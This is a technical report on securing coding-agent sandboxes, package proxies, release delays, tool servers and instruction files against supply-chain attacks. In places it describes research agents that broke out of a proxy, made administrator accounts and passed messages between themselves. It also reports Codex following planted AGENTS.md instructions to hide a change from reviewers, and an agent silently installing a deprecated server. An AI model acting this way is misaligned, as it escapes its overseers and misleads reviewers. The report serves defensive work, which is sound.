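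The separation fails if agents can reach both proxies. OpenAI's timeline records agents exchanging messages on a second Artifactory instance on 17 June. The machines that launch the sandboxes should use the trusted proxy. Otherwise, an agent could replace the image used to start the next sandbox.

A patch prevents further tampering but doesn't clean the copies already in the cache. After a suspected intrusion, the operator should delete them and download everything again from the original registries.

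### The Artifactory advisories since July 2026

On 27 July, JFrog published 13 Artifactory advisories and released version 7.161.15, which fixes nine of the flaws. The other four, including the token flaw that gave agents administrator access on 26 June, already had fixes in lower-numbered versions. Willison's count of eight, mentioned earlier, is probably lower because it covers only flaws credited to OpenAI staff.

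Three of the nine are SSRF flaws, and two let a caller gain higher privileges. Another is an unsafe deserialization flaw in package handling, apparently the one that agents used on 13 July. The other three let a caller write files outside their intended location, change restricted internal data, or read secrets from another repository's builds.

JFrog then released a series of further fixes for the same 7.161 line:

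| Date in 2026 | Version | Security changes |
|---|---|---|
| 27 July | 7.161.15 | Nine CVEs, five of them high severity |
| 12 August | 7.161.16 | 21 CVEs, including the image-cache flaw |
| 25 August | 7.161.19 | Four CVEs, including a high-severity SSRF flaw |
| 28 August | 7.161.20 | One critical CVE that allows administrator access without a login |
| 5 September | 7.161.24 | Remote installation of plugins off by default |
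| 26 October | 7.161.36 | Several high-severity flaws, with CVE numbers withheld |
| 2 November | 7.161.40 | Four CVEs in third-party components |

The September change closes a route that OpenAI's agents had used. After becoming administrators in June, they ran commands in Artifactory by installing plugins.

The first four releases fix 35 CVEs in about a month. JFrog's advisory list contains 43 entries for that period across all supported versions, compared with eight in all of 2024 and none in 2025. Much of the increase must come from people and models searching harder for flaws, since most of this code already existed. OpenAI staff took part in the search. Lutra Security's *Private Release Bundle versions may be disclosed under specific configurations* (2026) credits one of them with finding a minor flaw from the August batch.

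The critical flaw of 28 August, CVE-2026-82329, is the most urgent for anyone running their own Artifactory server. An attacker can exploit it with only a network connection to a server in its default configuration. HOL (2026), a vendor's blog, notes that the releases of 25 August were still vulnerable, so operators who installed them that day had to patch again three days later. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) mentions reports that attackers were exploiting the flaw.

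CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 2 September and added two older Artifactory flaws nine days later. Operators who had installed JFrog's fixes for the two older flaws were no longer exposed to them.

The Dutch government's cybersecurity centre, the NCSC (2026), lists severity scores of 6.5 to 6.8 for the July SSRF flaws. These count as medium, although a flaw of this class first gave OpenAI's agents a route to the internet. Sources can also give different scores for the same flaw. For one of the two that Oligo reported, the NCSC lists 7.1 and Infosecurity Magazine gives 5.4.

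In late November 2026, the newest version on JFrog's public page was 7.173.18, released on 3 November, and the latest entry in its list of advisories was dated 28 August. Customers have to log in to get the patch and its detailed notes. JFrog says it is withholding details of the October flaws to protect customers who have not yet upgraded. That is reasonable, but CVE scanners will miss these flaws. It is safer to install each new release of a supported version promptly, whether or not it comes with a CVE.

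### When removal is better than repair

OpenAI first rebuilt the proxy, but its agents got past it within two days. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. They also blocked the research sandboxes' access to Artifactory, and later removed Artifactory from that environment. OpenAI now lets high-risk workloads get internet content only through a cached service, and only where a specific workflow needs it. OpenAI can allow other research workloads to fetch live content case by case.

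JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) argues that the speed of fixing flaws has become the leading factor in security, and says that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. JFrog sells the product in question, but it is right that speed matters. If an operator had taken a week to install each of the four versions released between 27 July and 28 August, its proxy would have had publicly known, unpatched flaws on 24 of the 39 days up to 4 September. If the operator had taken one day for each, the proxy would have had such flaws on only four days.

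These figures exclude flaws that nobody had yet reported. JFrog does not say when its two days start. If they start with the discovery of the break-in on 5 July, agents were back on the internet about 52 hours later, through a flaw that JFrog did not yet know about.

JFrog also points out that it patches its hosted service immediately, while customers who run their own copies need more time. This is a good argument for using the hosted version in ordinary software development, but a weaker one for a sandbox, because the operator can't put a firewall around the vendor's server.

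Removal is the better choice where the agents can manage with an offline copy or a setup phase. The operator loses some convenience but gets rid of unknown flaws as well as known ones. The case for removal is stronger if a second previously unknown flaw turns up soon after a repair, or if an agent has had administrator rights, since it is then hard to be sure that no key, account or altered package remains.

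Repairing a proxy that serves only staff and build servers usually makes more sense than removing it. Without the proxy, hundreds of machines might download directly from public registries, and the company would lose its central record and its ability to block a bad package. The operator can block the agents from the proxy and keep patching it for everyone else.

Switching to a competing proxy is only a limited solution. A product with fewer published flaws may have had fewer people examining it, and after the summer of 2026 Artifactory could be one of the most closely examined package proxies in use. The October release suggests that people are still looking for flaws in it. In any case, a new proxy with the same unrestricted internet connection would not change what the agents can reach.

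## Deciding which packages an agent may install

Even a package proxy with no flaws delivers whatever the agent requests, including malicious packages. Besides protecting the proxy, the operator has to decide which packages and versions agents may get from it.

### How a bad package reaches an agent

An attacker can register a name that is one typo away from a popular package's name and wait for someone to make that typo. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites an early measurement by Tschacher in which people installed such lookalikes 45,334 times in two weeks across pip, npm and RubyGems. Some lookalikes, such as azurecore for azure-core, are as plausible as the real name.

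Language models can also invent package names. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2024) tested 16 models and found that about 5% of the packages recommended by commercial models and nearly 22% of those recommended by open models did not exist. If models keep producing the same invented name, an attacker can register it and wait for the next agent to request it. The models in that study are now long out of date. The newest measurement is a small control from 2026, in which Bagmar and Saraf gave seven models a project that used the Celery library without naming the package in its documentation. All seven worked out the right name in every run, but Celery is well known and its package has the obvious name, so this is weak evidence about obscure libraries.

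Many companies have internal packages whose names exist only on their own registry. If an attacker registers one of those names on a public registry with a higher version number, a package manager that consults both registries may choose the attacker's package. This attack is called dependency confusion. Birsan demonstrated it in 2021 against Apple, Microsoft and others, and attackers later used it against people installing PyTorch, a machine-learning library. A package proxy can prevent it by never looking up private names on a public registry.

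Setup instructions can send the agent to a different registry. Legitimate projects such as PyTorch, which distributes its GPU builds from its own address, do this too. An instruction to add a registry therefore looks routine even when the registry belongs to an attacker. To plant such an instruction, the attacker only has to get a change into a project's README file or dependency list.

The same files may specify an old package version with a known flaw, usually because nobody has updated them. Bagmar and Saraf cite a study by Singla and colleagues of 117,062 dependency changes, in which agents chose a version with a known vulnerability in 2.46% of cases and people did in 1.64%. An attacker can use the published flaw even though the package itself isn't malicious.

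Agents have the most trouble recognising a genuine package whose maintainer has lost control of it, because its name and registry are correct and its version is the newest.

### How well coding agents catch bad packages

Bagmar and Saraf's main experiment, from July 2026, tested what coding agents do when a project's ordinary setup files contain a trap. They told each agent to install the project's dependencies and check that its main module loaded, and did not mention security. They tested nine combinations of agent harness and model: Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5; GitHub's Copilot CLI with Opus and Sonnet; OpenAI's Codex CLI with three GPT models; and Cursor with automatic model selection.

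Each combination was tested on each trap 10 or 30 times. A run counted as a catch only if the agent avoided the bad package or warned about it before installing it. A later warning did not count, because the package's code could already have run. The table adds up the results for all nine combinations.

| Trap | Caught | Not caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling | 268 | 2 | 99% |
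| Swapped letters in a dependency list | 270 | 0 | 100% |
| Missing or changed hyphen | 217 | 53 | 80% |
| Lookalike name with a persuasive explanation | 234 | 36 | 87% |
| Different package names in two project files | 90 | 0 | 100% |
| List of 377 misspelled names | 44 | 46 | 49% |
| Internal registry that also serves a fake public package | 55 | 35 | 61% |
| Untrusted registry on the same machine | 17 | 73 | 19% |
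| Untrusted registry at a public web address | 30 | 60 | 33% |
| Extra registry hidden in a dependency list | 25 | 65 | 28% |
| Build file that changes the registry | 30 | 60 | 33% |
| Version with a known flaw | 0 | 270 | 0% |
| Error message recommending a package | 90 | 0 | 100% |

In nearly all the runs where the agent didn't catch the problem, it installed the bad package. The exceptions included runs in which Sonnet missed the altered build file but installed nothing bad because it wrongly assumed that the registry was offline.

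The agents were far better at noticing wrong names than wrong sources. Bagmar and Saraf suggest, without testing it, that this is because models have read many warnings about misspelled packages, while an extra registry is usually harmless. Five of the nine combinations caught the fake package on an internal registry every time, so Bagmar and Saraf's statement that agents missed source attacks almost everywhere is too strong for that attack.

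The totals combine widely different results. Opus in Claude Code caught every trap in every run except the version with a known flaw, while Cursor installed the package with the altered hyphen in 28 of 30 runs. Results also varied between harnesses running the same model. Opus caught the untrusted registry on its own machine in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. The pattern reversed for Sonnet with a registry at a public address, which it caught in none of 10 runs in Claude Code and all 10 in Copilot CLI.

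Bagmar and Saraf attribute Claude Code's success to its pause before each command, and the reversal to Copilot CLI's security instructions. Both explanations are plausible, but the harnesses differ in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. An operator who switches to another harness should repeat any such tests, even if the model stays the same.

Security instructions helped only with the problem they mentioned. When Bagmar and Saraf told the Codex models to check where packages came from, the models detected the hidden registry 93% of the time, up from 0%, but still installed the vulnerable version every time. A separate instruction to check versions against known flaws raised Sonnet's refusals from 2 of 10 to 10 of 10. Without such an instruction, Opus often named the flaw, but only after installing the package.

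Bagmar and Saraf also wrote a program that checks names, sources and versions before Claude Code can run pip. It caught ten of the eleven traps and wrongly flagged only 5 of the 1,000 most-downloaded Python packages. The trap it missed was the error message, which every model had caught. The result is promising for about 400 lines of code, but they tested the program on the same traps they had built it to catch. It also checks only pip commands, so an agent can bypass it by installing packages with another tool.

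The experiment has other limits. Most traps had a single version, there was no comparison with people, and a registry on the same machine can be a legitimate development tool. The experiment also did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. They may do better, but the more capable model was not always the safer one here. In Claude Code, the small Haiku model caught more altered hyphens than Sonnet did.

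The agents in the experiment could also contact any registry. In a sandbox that can reach only the operator's proxy, an instruction to use an attacker's registry fails whether or not the model detects a problem. The proxy can't detect that a package on a permitted registry has the wrong name, so catching that error still depends on the model's judgement or an additional check.

### Trusted packages that became malicious in 2026

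LiteLLM is a Python library that lets programs use many companies' language models through one interface. *How we caught the Axios supply chain attack* (Desimone, 2026) reports that a group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a security scanner, on 19 March and stole credentials from the build systems that used it, including LiteLLM's publishing credentials. On 24 March, the group published two malicious versions of LiteLLM that collected passwords and keys.

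PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) records more than 119,000 downloads of those versions before PyPI blocked them. It puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure is probably more reliable because PyPI runs the registry. The group next targeted Telnyx, a library for telephone services, and the malicious versions stayed up for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

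A week after the LiteLLM attack, an unrelated attacker took over axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests. Veracode's *Breaking Down the Axios Supply Chain Attack* puts axios's downloads at more than 100 million a week. According to the maintainer's account, which Solar Designer (2026) quotes on a security mailing list, the attackers prepared for about two weeks. They posed as the founder of a real company, invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace and arranged a video meeting. During the meeting, the maintainer installed malware disguised as a missing component, which gave the attackers control of the computer.

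On 31 March, the attackers published two malicious versions of axios. They did not change the library's own code but added one dependency, whose install script downloaded the malware. SecureLayer7's *Axios NPM Supply Chain Attack* puts the first confirmed infection 89 seconds after publication. Users reported the problem on the project's page, but the attackers used the maintainer's account to delete some of the reports. npm removed the malicious versions after about three hours.

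In May, TeamPCP released a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud, which steals publishing credentials and uses them to infect more packages. It spread through TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that 84 malicious versions were published in six minutes. In total, the worm infected more than 170 packages, according to SC Media. The attackers could publish TanStack releases without a maintainer's password because the automated release system used stored build files that an outside contributor could change. The remedy is to keep files from outside contributions away from the job that publishes releases.

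The worm also targeted coding assistants. VentureBeat reports that it added itself to Claude Code's settings, so that it ran at the start of a session, and to the tasks in the editor VS Code, so that it ran when someone opened a folder. Removing the infected package therefore did not remove the malware. The worm also copied the assistants' tool-server settings, which often contain keys to other services.

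TeamPCP then published the worm's code. On 1 June, a modified version called Miasma infected 32 Red Hat packages. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces the attack to a malicious VS Code extension that had compromised a GitHub account three days earlier. The attackers also changed configuration files so that opening the project would infect other developers' computers. Red Hat found no compromised versions in its released products.

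Two days later, another variant infected 57 more packages in under two hours. On 5 June the attack reached Microsoft, and GitHub disabled 73 of the company's repositories, according to Dataminr. Investigators could not rule out a copycat, because by then anyone could use the published code (Hartman, 2026, *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*).

### What each installation control blocks

Pinning a package's version and hash blocks both malicious new releases of a trusted package and tampering in a proxy's cache. Users of LiteLLM's official container image, which pinned its dependencies, were not affected. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations at the time took the newest version.

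The hash matters as much as the version number. A release on PyPI, Python's package registry, can contain several files, and until July 2026 someone with a stolen publishing token could add another file to a release that was years old. PyPI now rejects new files for releases older than 14 days, according to an announcement by Seth Larson quoted in Willison (2026). PyPI's maintainers knew of no attack that had used this gap, but checking only the version number would not have protected against one.

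Pins don't help when an agent installs a library for the first time, which agents often do. If an agent creates the lock file while a malicious version is available, every later installation from that file will include the malware. A pin can also lock in a package with a lookalike name or a version with a known flaw. This is another reason to let agents use only approved lock files, which somebody then has to keep up to date.

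Disabling install scripts would have stopped the axios malware, which an install script launched. Red Hat's packages in the first Miasma wave also used an install script. Disabling these scripts would not have stopped the LiteLLM malware. VPNCentral's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions* reports that this malware was in ordinary library code and, in one of the two versions, also in a file that Python runs whenever it starts.

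The Miasma variant of 3 June moved its trigger from the package's list of scripts to a file that normally controls the compilation of native code, so monitors that read only the script list missed it. npm's option for disabling scripts normally blocks such compilation too, but an operator should verify this with a harmless test package. With scripts disabled, packages that need compiling may not work. The operator can compile those in advance on a separate machine or permit scripts for a few named packages.

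An approved list permits only packages that somebody has chosen. If the proxy enforces the list, it blocks lookalike and invented names even when the model fails to detect them. The list also helps against dependency confusion if each private name on it is tied to the private registry. But axios would have been on almost any list for JavaScript work, so a list of names doesn't protect against a compromised maintainer. Listing exact versions helps, but somebody then has to approve every update.

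Dependencies make lists of approved packages long. Bagmar and Saraf cite a finding by Zimmermann and colleagues that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. For open-ended research, the proxy could instead automatically admit packages that have existed for several months and have many users, and send the rest to a person for review. That would stop most newly registered malicious packages, but it would also delay some useful new libraries.

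Provenance is a signed record of the source code and build system that produced a package. It can expose somebody who publishes directly from a stolen account. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) shows that axios 1.14.0 came from the project's automated release system, while the malicious 1.14.1 did not. A rule that rejects a release when this record disappears would have blocked 1.14.1. It would probably have admitted the other malicious version, 0.30.4, because the project still published that older series with an ordinary token.

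Provenance checks failed against the attacks on TanStack and Red Hat because the attackers had compromised the legitimate build systems, so the malicious packages carried genuine records. Microsoft (2026) also found authentic provenance signatures on the malicious Red Hat packages. A valid record is evidence that a package came from its usual build system, but it doesn't show whether an attacker controlled that system.

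Scanning can mean checking a package's version against a catalogue of known flaws, which catches the vulnerable versions that every agent in Bagmar and Saraf's experiment installed. It can also mean examining the contents of a release, which is necessary to find new malware.

Desimone's scanner does this by downloading the old and new versions, without installing either, and asking a language model whether the differences look malicious. He built it in an afternoon, ran it on his laptop and had it watch the 15,000 most-downloaded packages. It flagged axios three days later and had produced no false alarms, though three days is too short to estimate its error rate reliably. Such a scanner can miss malware in less popular packages or in changes that the model classifies as harmless.

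A scanner that installs packages needs a sandbox without valuable credentials. SC Media reports that a model Anthropic was testing published a malicious package, a security vendor's scanner installed it, and the model used the exposed credentials to enter the vendor's systems.

Packages should be scanned before installation, because later checks can miss malware. The axios malware replaced its own package description after running, so the installed folder looked clean. United Nations University's *When Trust Becomes a Weapon* warns that neither npm's audit command nor a manual inspection of the folder would reveal the malware. A machine that installed a compromised version needs new credentials and a rebuild even if a later scan finds nothing.

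### Release delay

A release delay blocks installation of a package version until it has been public for a set time. It relies on people finding malware quickly, as they did in LiteLLM, Telnyx and axios, where it was removed within four hours.

Suppose a fleet of agents makes 100 fresh installs of a package an hour. If every install takes the newest version and a malicious version is live for three hours, about 300 installs receive it. If agents must wait until a version is three days old, none do, because the registry removes the malicious version 69 hours before they could install it.

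If r is the number of installs per hour, T the number of hours the bad version stays available and D the delay in hours, the number of bad installs is

r × max(0, T − D).

If the malware stays up for four days, the three-day delay reduces the number of bad installs from 9,600 to 2,400. If it stays up for 30 days, the number falls only from 72,000 to 64,800. The benefit therefore depends almost entirely on whether somebody finds the malware before the delay ends.

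The figure of 300 bad installs is also an upper estimate for many fleets, because some installs use pinned versions. If 40–50% of installs were unpinned, as PyPI estimated for LiteLLM, the fleet would make 120 to 150 bad installs without a delay.

The following settings apply a three-day delay in four common package managers, along with the other controls that each supports.

| Package manager | Use recorded versions | Prevent code from running during installation | Three-day delay |
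|---|---|---|---|
| pip | `--require-hashes` | `--only-binary :all:` | `uploaded-prior-to = P3D` |
| uv | `uv sync --locked` | `--no-build` | `exclude-newer = "P3D"` |
| npm | `npm ci` | `--ignore-scripts` | `min-release-age=3` |
| pnpm | `--frozen-lockfile` | `--ignore-scripts` | `minimumReleaseAge: 4320` |

P3D means three days, while pnpm takes the delay in minutes. In pip, version 26.0 accepts only a fixed date, and PyPI announced the relative setting for version 26.1. These options are recent and still changing, so the operator should test them by requesting a package version published the same day, which the package manager should refuse. The test should go through the proxy, because the delay works only if the proxy passes on the publication date.

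Settings inside the sandbox protect against accidents, but an agent can override them on the command line, and PyPI's guidance explains how to do so for an urgent update. The proxy should therefore enforce the rule for every request. Cloudsmith, which sells a package registry with this function, makes the same argument about human developers, who may forget to configure their machines.

OpenAI's experience supports central enforcement. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* says the company began introducing release delays and provenance checks after the axios attack. The May worm infected two employees' devices that had not yet received the new settings. The provenance checks might not have stopped it, since TanStack's malicious packages had valid provenance records. Even a one-day delay probably would have, because an outside researcher publicly identified the packages within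 20 minutes (Linsley, 2026, *Postmortem*).

The main drawback of a delay is that security fixes arrive late. In the example fleet, a three-day wait means another 7,200 installs of the flawed version after a fix is available, when attackers can read about the flaw. That number isn't comparable to the 300 malicious installs, because a malicious package attacks every machine that runs it, while a flawed one causes harm only if an attacker can reach the flaw. A three-day wait is usually reasonable for a library in a short-lived sandbox, but not for the proxy itself or anything that faces the internet.

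The operator can also exempt security fixes from the delay. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose dependency updates, do this by default, according to PyPI. The exemption should apply only when an independent advisory names the fixed version. If the maintainer's own release note were enough to qualify, an attacker who had taken over the maintainer's account could bypass the delay by labeling malware a security fix.

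Another objection is that a delay relies on other people to find the malware. If everyone waited three days, there would be no early victims to notice that something was wrong. The LiteLLM case supports this worry. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*, people discovered the malware because a bug made it start endless copies of itself and crash a machine. If the attackers had been more careful, the malware could have remained available much longer.

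But other discoveries did not depend on a victim. Desimone's scanner found the compromised axios release by reading its changes, and Phoenix Security's *Miasma NPM Supply Chain Attack* reports that two scanning companies flagged the Red Hat packages within the first hour. These scanners examine releases as soon as they appear, however long everyone else waits. This weakens the objection, provided that enough organisations keep scanning.

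The record of quick discoveries is also biased because it omits malware that nobody has found yet. An attacker who expects a three-day delay can write code that looks harmless and does nothing for a month. A longer delay gives scanners more time but also delays every ordinary update. Operators can rely less on others to find malware by scanning each new version themselves while it waits. The scan adds no further delay for the agents, and operators can keep a suspicious release blocked until a person has looked at it.

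## Checking the agent's own software, tool servers and instruction files

The package controls apply to what an agent installs during a task. The agent's own software, which is installed beforehand, can also be flawed or malicious, and so can the text files that the model follows as instructions. An attacker who controls either can use the agent's existing permissions.

### What runs and steers an agent

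The harness enforces the agent's permissions, so a flaw in the harness can make those permissions useless. Many developers run the harness as an extension of their code editor. Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software* reports that the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor, offered malicious versions of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026. The malicious versions collected information about developers' machines and tried to install a backdoor. They may have reached up to 5,000 users.

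A tool server often holds a login for the system it connects to. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes an administrator's workstation at Corelight, a network security company. In one week, the workstation's tool servers made more than 1,600 connections to 11 management systems, including the firewall. Malicious code in any of those servers would have had that server's access.

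A skill is a text file with instructions for a particular kind of task, such as preparing a software release, and it can come with scripts. A plugin bundles skills and other additions so users can install them together. Project instruction files, such as AGENTS.md for Codex and CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, describe a project's conventions, and the harness adds them to the model's input.

Skills are harder to check than tool servers. An operator can log each tool request and its result, but a skill's effect depends on the rest of the conversation, so nobody can list in advance everything it might lead the agent to do. The security company Noma makes this distinction in a white paper covered by Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026).

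Many of these components come from npm, PyPI and similar registries. *Package security problems for AI agents* (2026) points out that stolen maintainer accounts and malicious uploads threaten them just as they threaten ordinary packages. The package proxy and its release delay can cover components from those registries, but not a skill that a developer copies from a website.

### Five flaws in coding agents and MCP software

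Chu traces every attack on agents' tools in the surveyed papers to misplaced trust. Misplaced trust also explains the five flaws below, which researchers reported in 2025 and 2026.

Some harnesses could once connect only to tool servers on the same machine, and a program called mcp-remote linked them to servers elsewhere. During login, the remote server supplied the address of a login page, and mcp-remote opened it without checking it properly. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) shows that once a user connected, a malicious server could use this to run programs on the user's machine, and on Windows, any command. If the connection was unencrypted, somebody else on the local network could pose as the server.

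The same weakness turned up more than a year later in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw*, OpenCode let a tool server's login address reach a Windows command shell, apparently through the same small library that mcp-remote had used. Pillar Security, which found the flaw, says the software must both check the address and prevent the shell from treating any part of it as a command.

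MCP Inspector, Anthropic's program for testing tool servers, accepted commands without a login because it was meant to run where only the developer could reach it, but a web page open in the developer's browser could reach it too. Lumelsky (2025), in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, showed that visiting a malicious website could give the site's owner control of the developer's machine. The fixed version requires a secret token for each session and refuses requests from unknown websites.

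A flaw called Plugin4Shell affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. A marketplace can pin a plugin to a reviewed version. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports that all four agents requested the pinned version but did not check that they had received it, so whoever controlled the plugin's repository could substitute other code. Claude Code and Codex also update plugins in the background, so the substituted code could replace a plugin that was already installed. The fix is to check that the installed version matches the pin before running the plugin. AIR has a commercial interest because it sells its own plugin marketplace, but Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their products after its report.

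Anthropic's old reference server for Puppeteer, a program that controls a web browser, can start other programs instead of the browser. An attacker who reaches the agent with a prompt injection can therefore run any command on the machine. The harness allows this because the user has already approved web browsing, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026).

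GCVE's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025) shows that JFrog reserved a CVE number for the mcp-remote flaw on 23 June 2025 and published the flaw on 9 July, when a fix was available. Wiz's *CVE-2025-49596* dates the first report of the MCP Inspector flaw to 26 March 2025 and its CVE to 13 June. AIR told the makers about Plugin4Shell in June 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026).

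| Component | Severity | Fixed version | Time to patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| mcp-remote | CVSS 9.6 | 0.1.16 | Fix available within 16 days of the CVE reservation |
| MCP Inspector | CVSS 9.4 | 0.14.1 | 79 days from first report to CVE |
| Four coding agents (Plugin4Shell) | High, according to AIR | Claude Code 2.1.179, Codex 0.146.0 | Under four months for these two |
| OpenCode | CVSS 9.8, by Pillar's estimate | 1.18.33 | About a month |
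| Puppeteer server | High | None | No patch planned |

In mid-September 2026, Copilot and Gemini CLI still had no fix for Plugin4Shell. ilSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that GitHub said its hosting service blocks the names the attack relies on. AIR replied that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts. An operator who uses Copilot should therefore allow only plugins hosted on GitHub. Google has retired Gemini CLI and directs users to its Antigravity product, so anyone still running Gemini CLI should replace it.

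Scanners that rely on the CVE catalogue will miss some of these flaws. Anomaly, which makes OpenCode, released its fix without a CVE or an advisory, and the flaws in the Puppeteer server have no CVE numbers either.

Makers and researchers also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Anomaly told Pillar that malicious tool servers were outside its threat model. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports a broader claim by OX Security, which sells security products, that MCP itself lets attackers run commands. The claim is about how a harness starts a tool server on its own machine. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk Insights for Security Leaders* reports Anthropic's answer that this is by design.

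Anthropic's position is reasonable, because that setting exists to start a program. But anyone who can edit the setting can run code, so the operator has to protect it. Anomaly's position is harder to defend, because users expect a remote server to answer requests and have no reason to think that connecting to it lets it run programs on their machines.

### When a package rewrites the agent's instructions

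NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test of what a malicious package can do through an instruction file. NVIDIA's security testers wrote a small Go program and a malicious library for it to use, then asked Codex to change the greeting the program printed. Codex had no internet access while it worked.

When Codex built the program, the library ran, checked that it was in a Codex environment and wrote a new AGENTS.md file. The file contained instructions to add a five-minute delay to the program and not to mention it. Codex followed both instructions and added a code comment intended to stop another model from mentioning the delay when summarising the change for reviewers. The delay was harmless, but an attacker could ask for a backdoor in the same way.

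OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack adds no significant risk beyond that of any compromised dependency. A good argument for this is that NVIDIA's library could already run code in the environment, so it could have added the delay to the program itself.

OpenAI's reply applies better to NVIDIA's test than to an agent with many tools. A malicious library has only the access of the environment it runs in, but the agent may also have tool servers outside it. For example, code in a sandbox that can't contact the company's mail server could write instructions for an agent that can send mail. Reviewers may also trust a change more when the agent presents it as part of the work they requested.

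The website getcommit.dev describes TrapDoor, a campaign of 34 malicious packages that planted CLAUDE.md files and the equivalent files for Cursor. The instructions in these files directed the assistant to run a supposed security scan that collected login keys. They contained characters that most text editors don't display, so a person who opened such a file could easily think it was harmless.

### How common malicious tool servers and skills are

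OX Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, including tool servers, skills, and packages from npm and PyPI. Infosecurity Magazine reports percentages of the tool servers and skills that OX flagged as suspicious, rather than of everything it examined. Two other security vendors, Island (in *Your AI can be given secret instructions in plain English*) and Snyk (which scanned about 4,000 skills), give percentages of all the items they scanned. In the table, tool poisoning means putting malicious instructions in a tool's description.

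| Finding | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | Tool servers flagged by OX |
| Code that runs on installation or loading | 16% | Tool servers flagged by OX |
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 26% | Skills flagged by OX |
| Code that runs on installation or loading | 0% | Skills flagged by OX |
| Signs of manipulated instructions or output | About 3.3% | All server builds examined by Island |
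| At least one critical problem | 13.4% | All skills scanned by Snyk |
| At least one problem of any severity | 36.82% | All skills scanned by Snyk |

The 22% is a share of the tool servers OX flagged, not of all tool servers. If OX had flagged one server in 20, for example, only 1.1% of all servers would be trying to manipulate agents. Infosecurity Magazine does not give the number flagged, so readers cannot calculate the share of all servers from its article.

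Even the share of all items with a problem can exaggerate the danger. Snyk's critical problems, for example, include exposed passwords, which are a mistake by the skill's author and not an attack. In Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, an automated scan found critical problems in 534 skills, while staff who checked flagged skills by hand confirmed 76 as highly malicious. The two counts may not cover the same skills, but if they do, about one in seven skills with a critical problem was confirmed malicious.

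OX's figures are more useful for deciding what to look for. None of the skills it flagged ran code on installation, so a scanner that looks only for such code would have found none of them. OX also reports that 82% were malicious in the first version it saw, which must mean 82% of malicious or flagged tool servers, since most tool servers are not malicious. Desimone's method of comparing a new release with the previous one would not work on that 82%, because there was no clean release to compare against.

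### How to approve a component

The first step is an inventory. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) divides the MCP ecosystem into hosts, registries and servers, and the inventory can use the same division. For each tool server, it should record which harness uses it, where it came from and what it can contact. The inventory should also include skills, plugins, editor extensions and instruction files.

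To compile this inventory, the operator has to read the harness's settings on every machine. Many harnesses start tool servers with a launcher that downloads and runs them in one step, so the servers appear in neither the project's dependency files nor the machine's list of installed programs.

Agents can also add tool servers that nobody has approved. The security company Glow examined coding sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a retired server. In 98% of them, the agent had apparently supplied the old name from its training data. Because Glow selected only sessions that involved a retired server, this figure doesn't measure how often agents make the mistake. Help Net Security reports that in one session the agent looked up the package, saw that it was deprecated and installed it anyway without telling the user.

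Many harnesses can run a check before each command, and the operator can use this check to block any tool server that is not on the approved list. A prohibition in the instruction file is weaker because it depends on the model following it.

Next, the operator identifies who publishes the component and confirms that the publisher's own website or documentation links to it. A marketplace listing is poor evidence because nine of the 11 MCP marketplaces OX tested accepted OX's malicious server without review. OX could find a source owner for only 70% of tool servers, compared with 93% of npm packages. If the operator can't identify the publisher, they should either reject the component or have someone review the code and maintain a private copy.

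A known publisher does not guarantee that software is safe either. *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that attackers published two malicious versions of the framework's package in November 2026. AIR also reports that new owners had taken over the repositories of 925 skills without the maintainers' consent, affecting 134,000 agents.

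The operator then pins the versions of the component and all its dependencies. At Corelight, a tool server pinned to one exact release ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the encryption package. The launcher used the specified server version but ignored the project's lock file, so it chose new dependencies whenever it rebuilt the server. Corelight also reviewed 35 tool servers and found that 23 had recommended installation methods that could fetch new dependencies in this way.

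Suppose that 20 machines each rebuild a tool server every 48 hours, and that a malicious version of one of its dependencies is available for three hours. Each machine has a chance of 3/48, or about 6%, of installing it. If the machines rebuild at independent times, the chance that at least one of them installs it is

1 − (1 − 3/48)²⁰ ≈ 72%.

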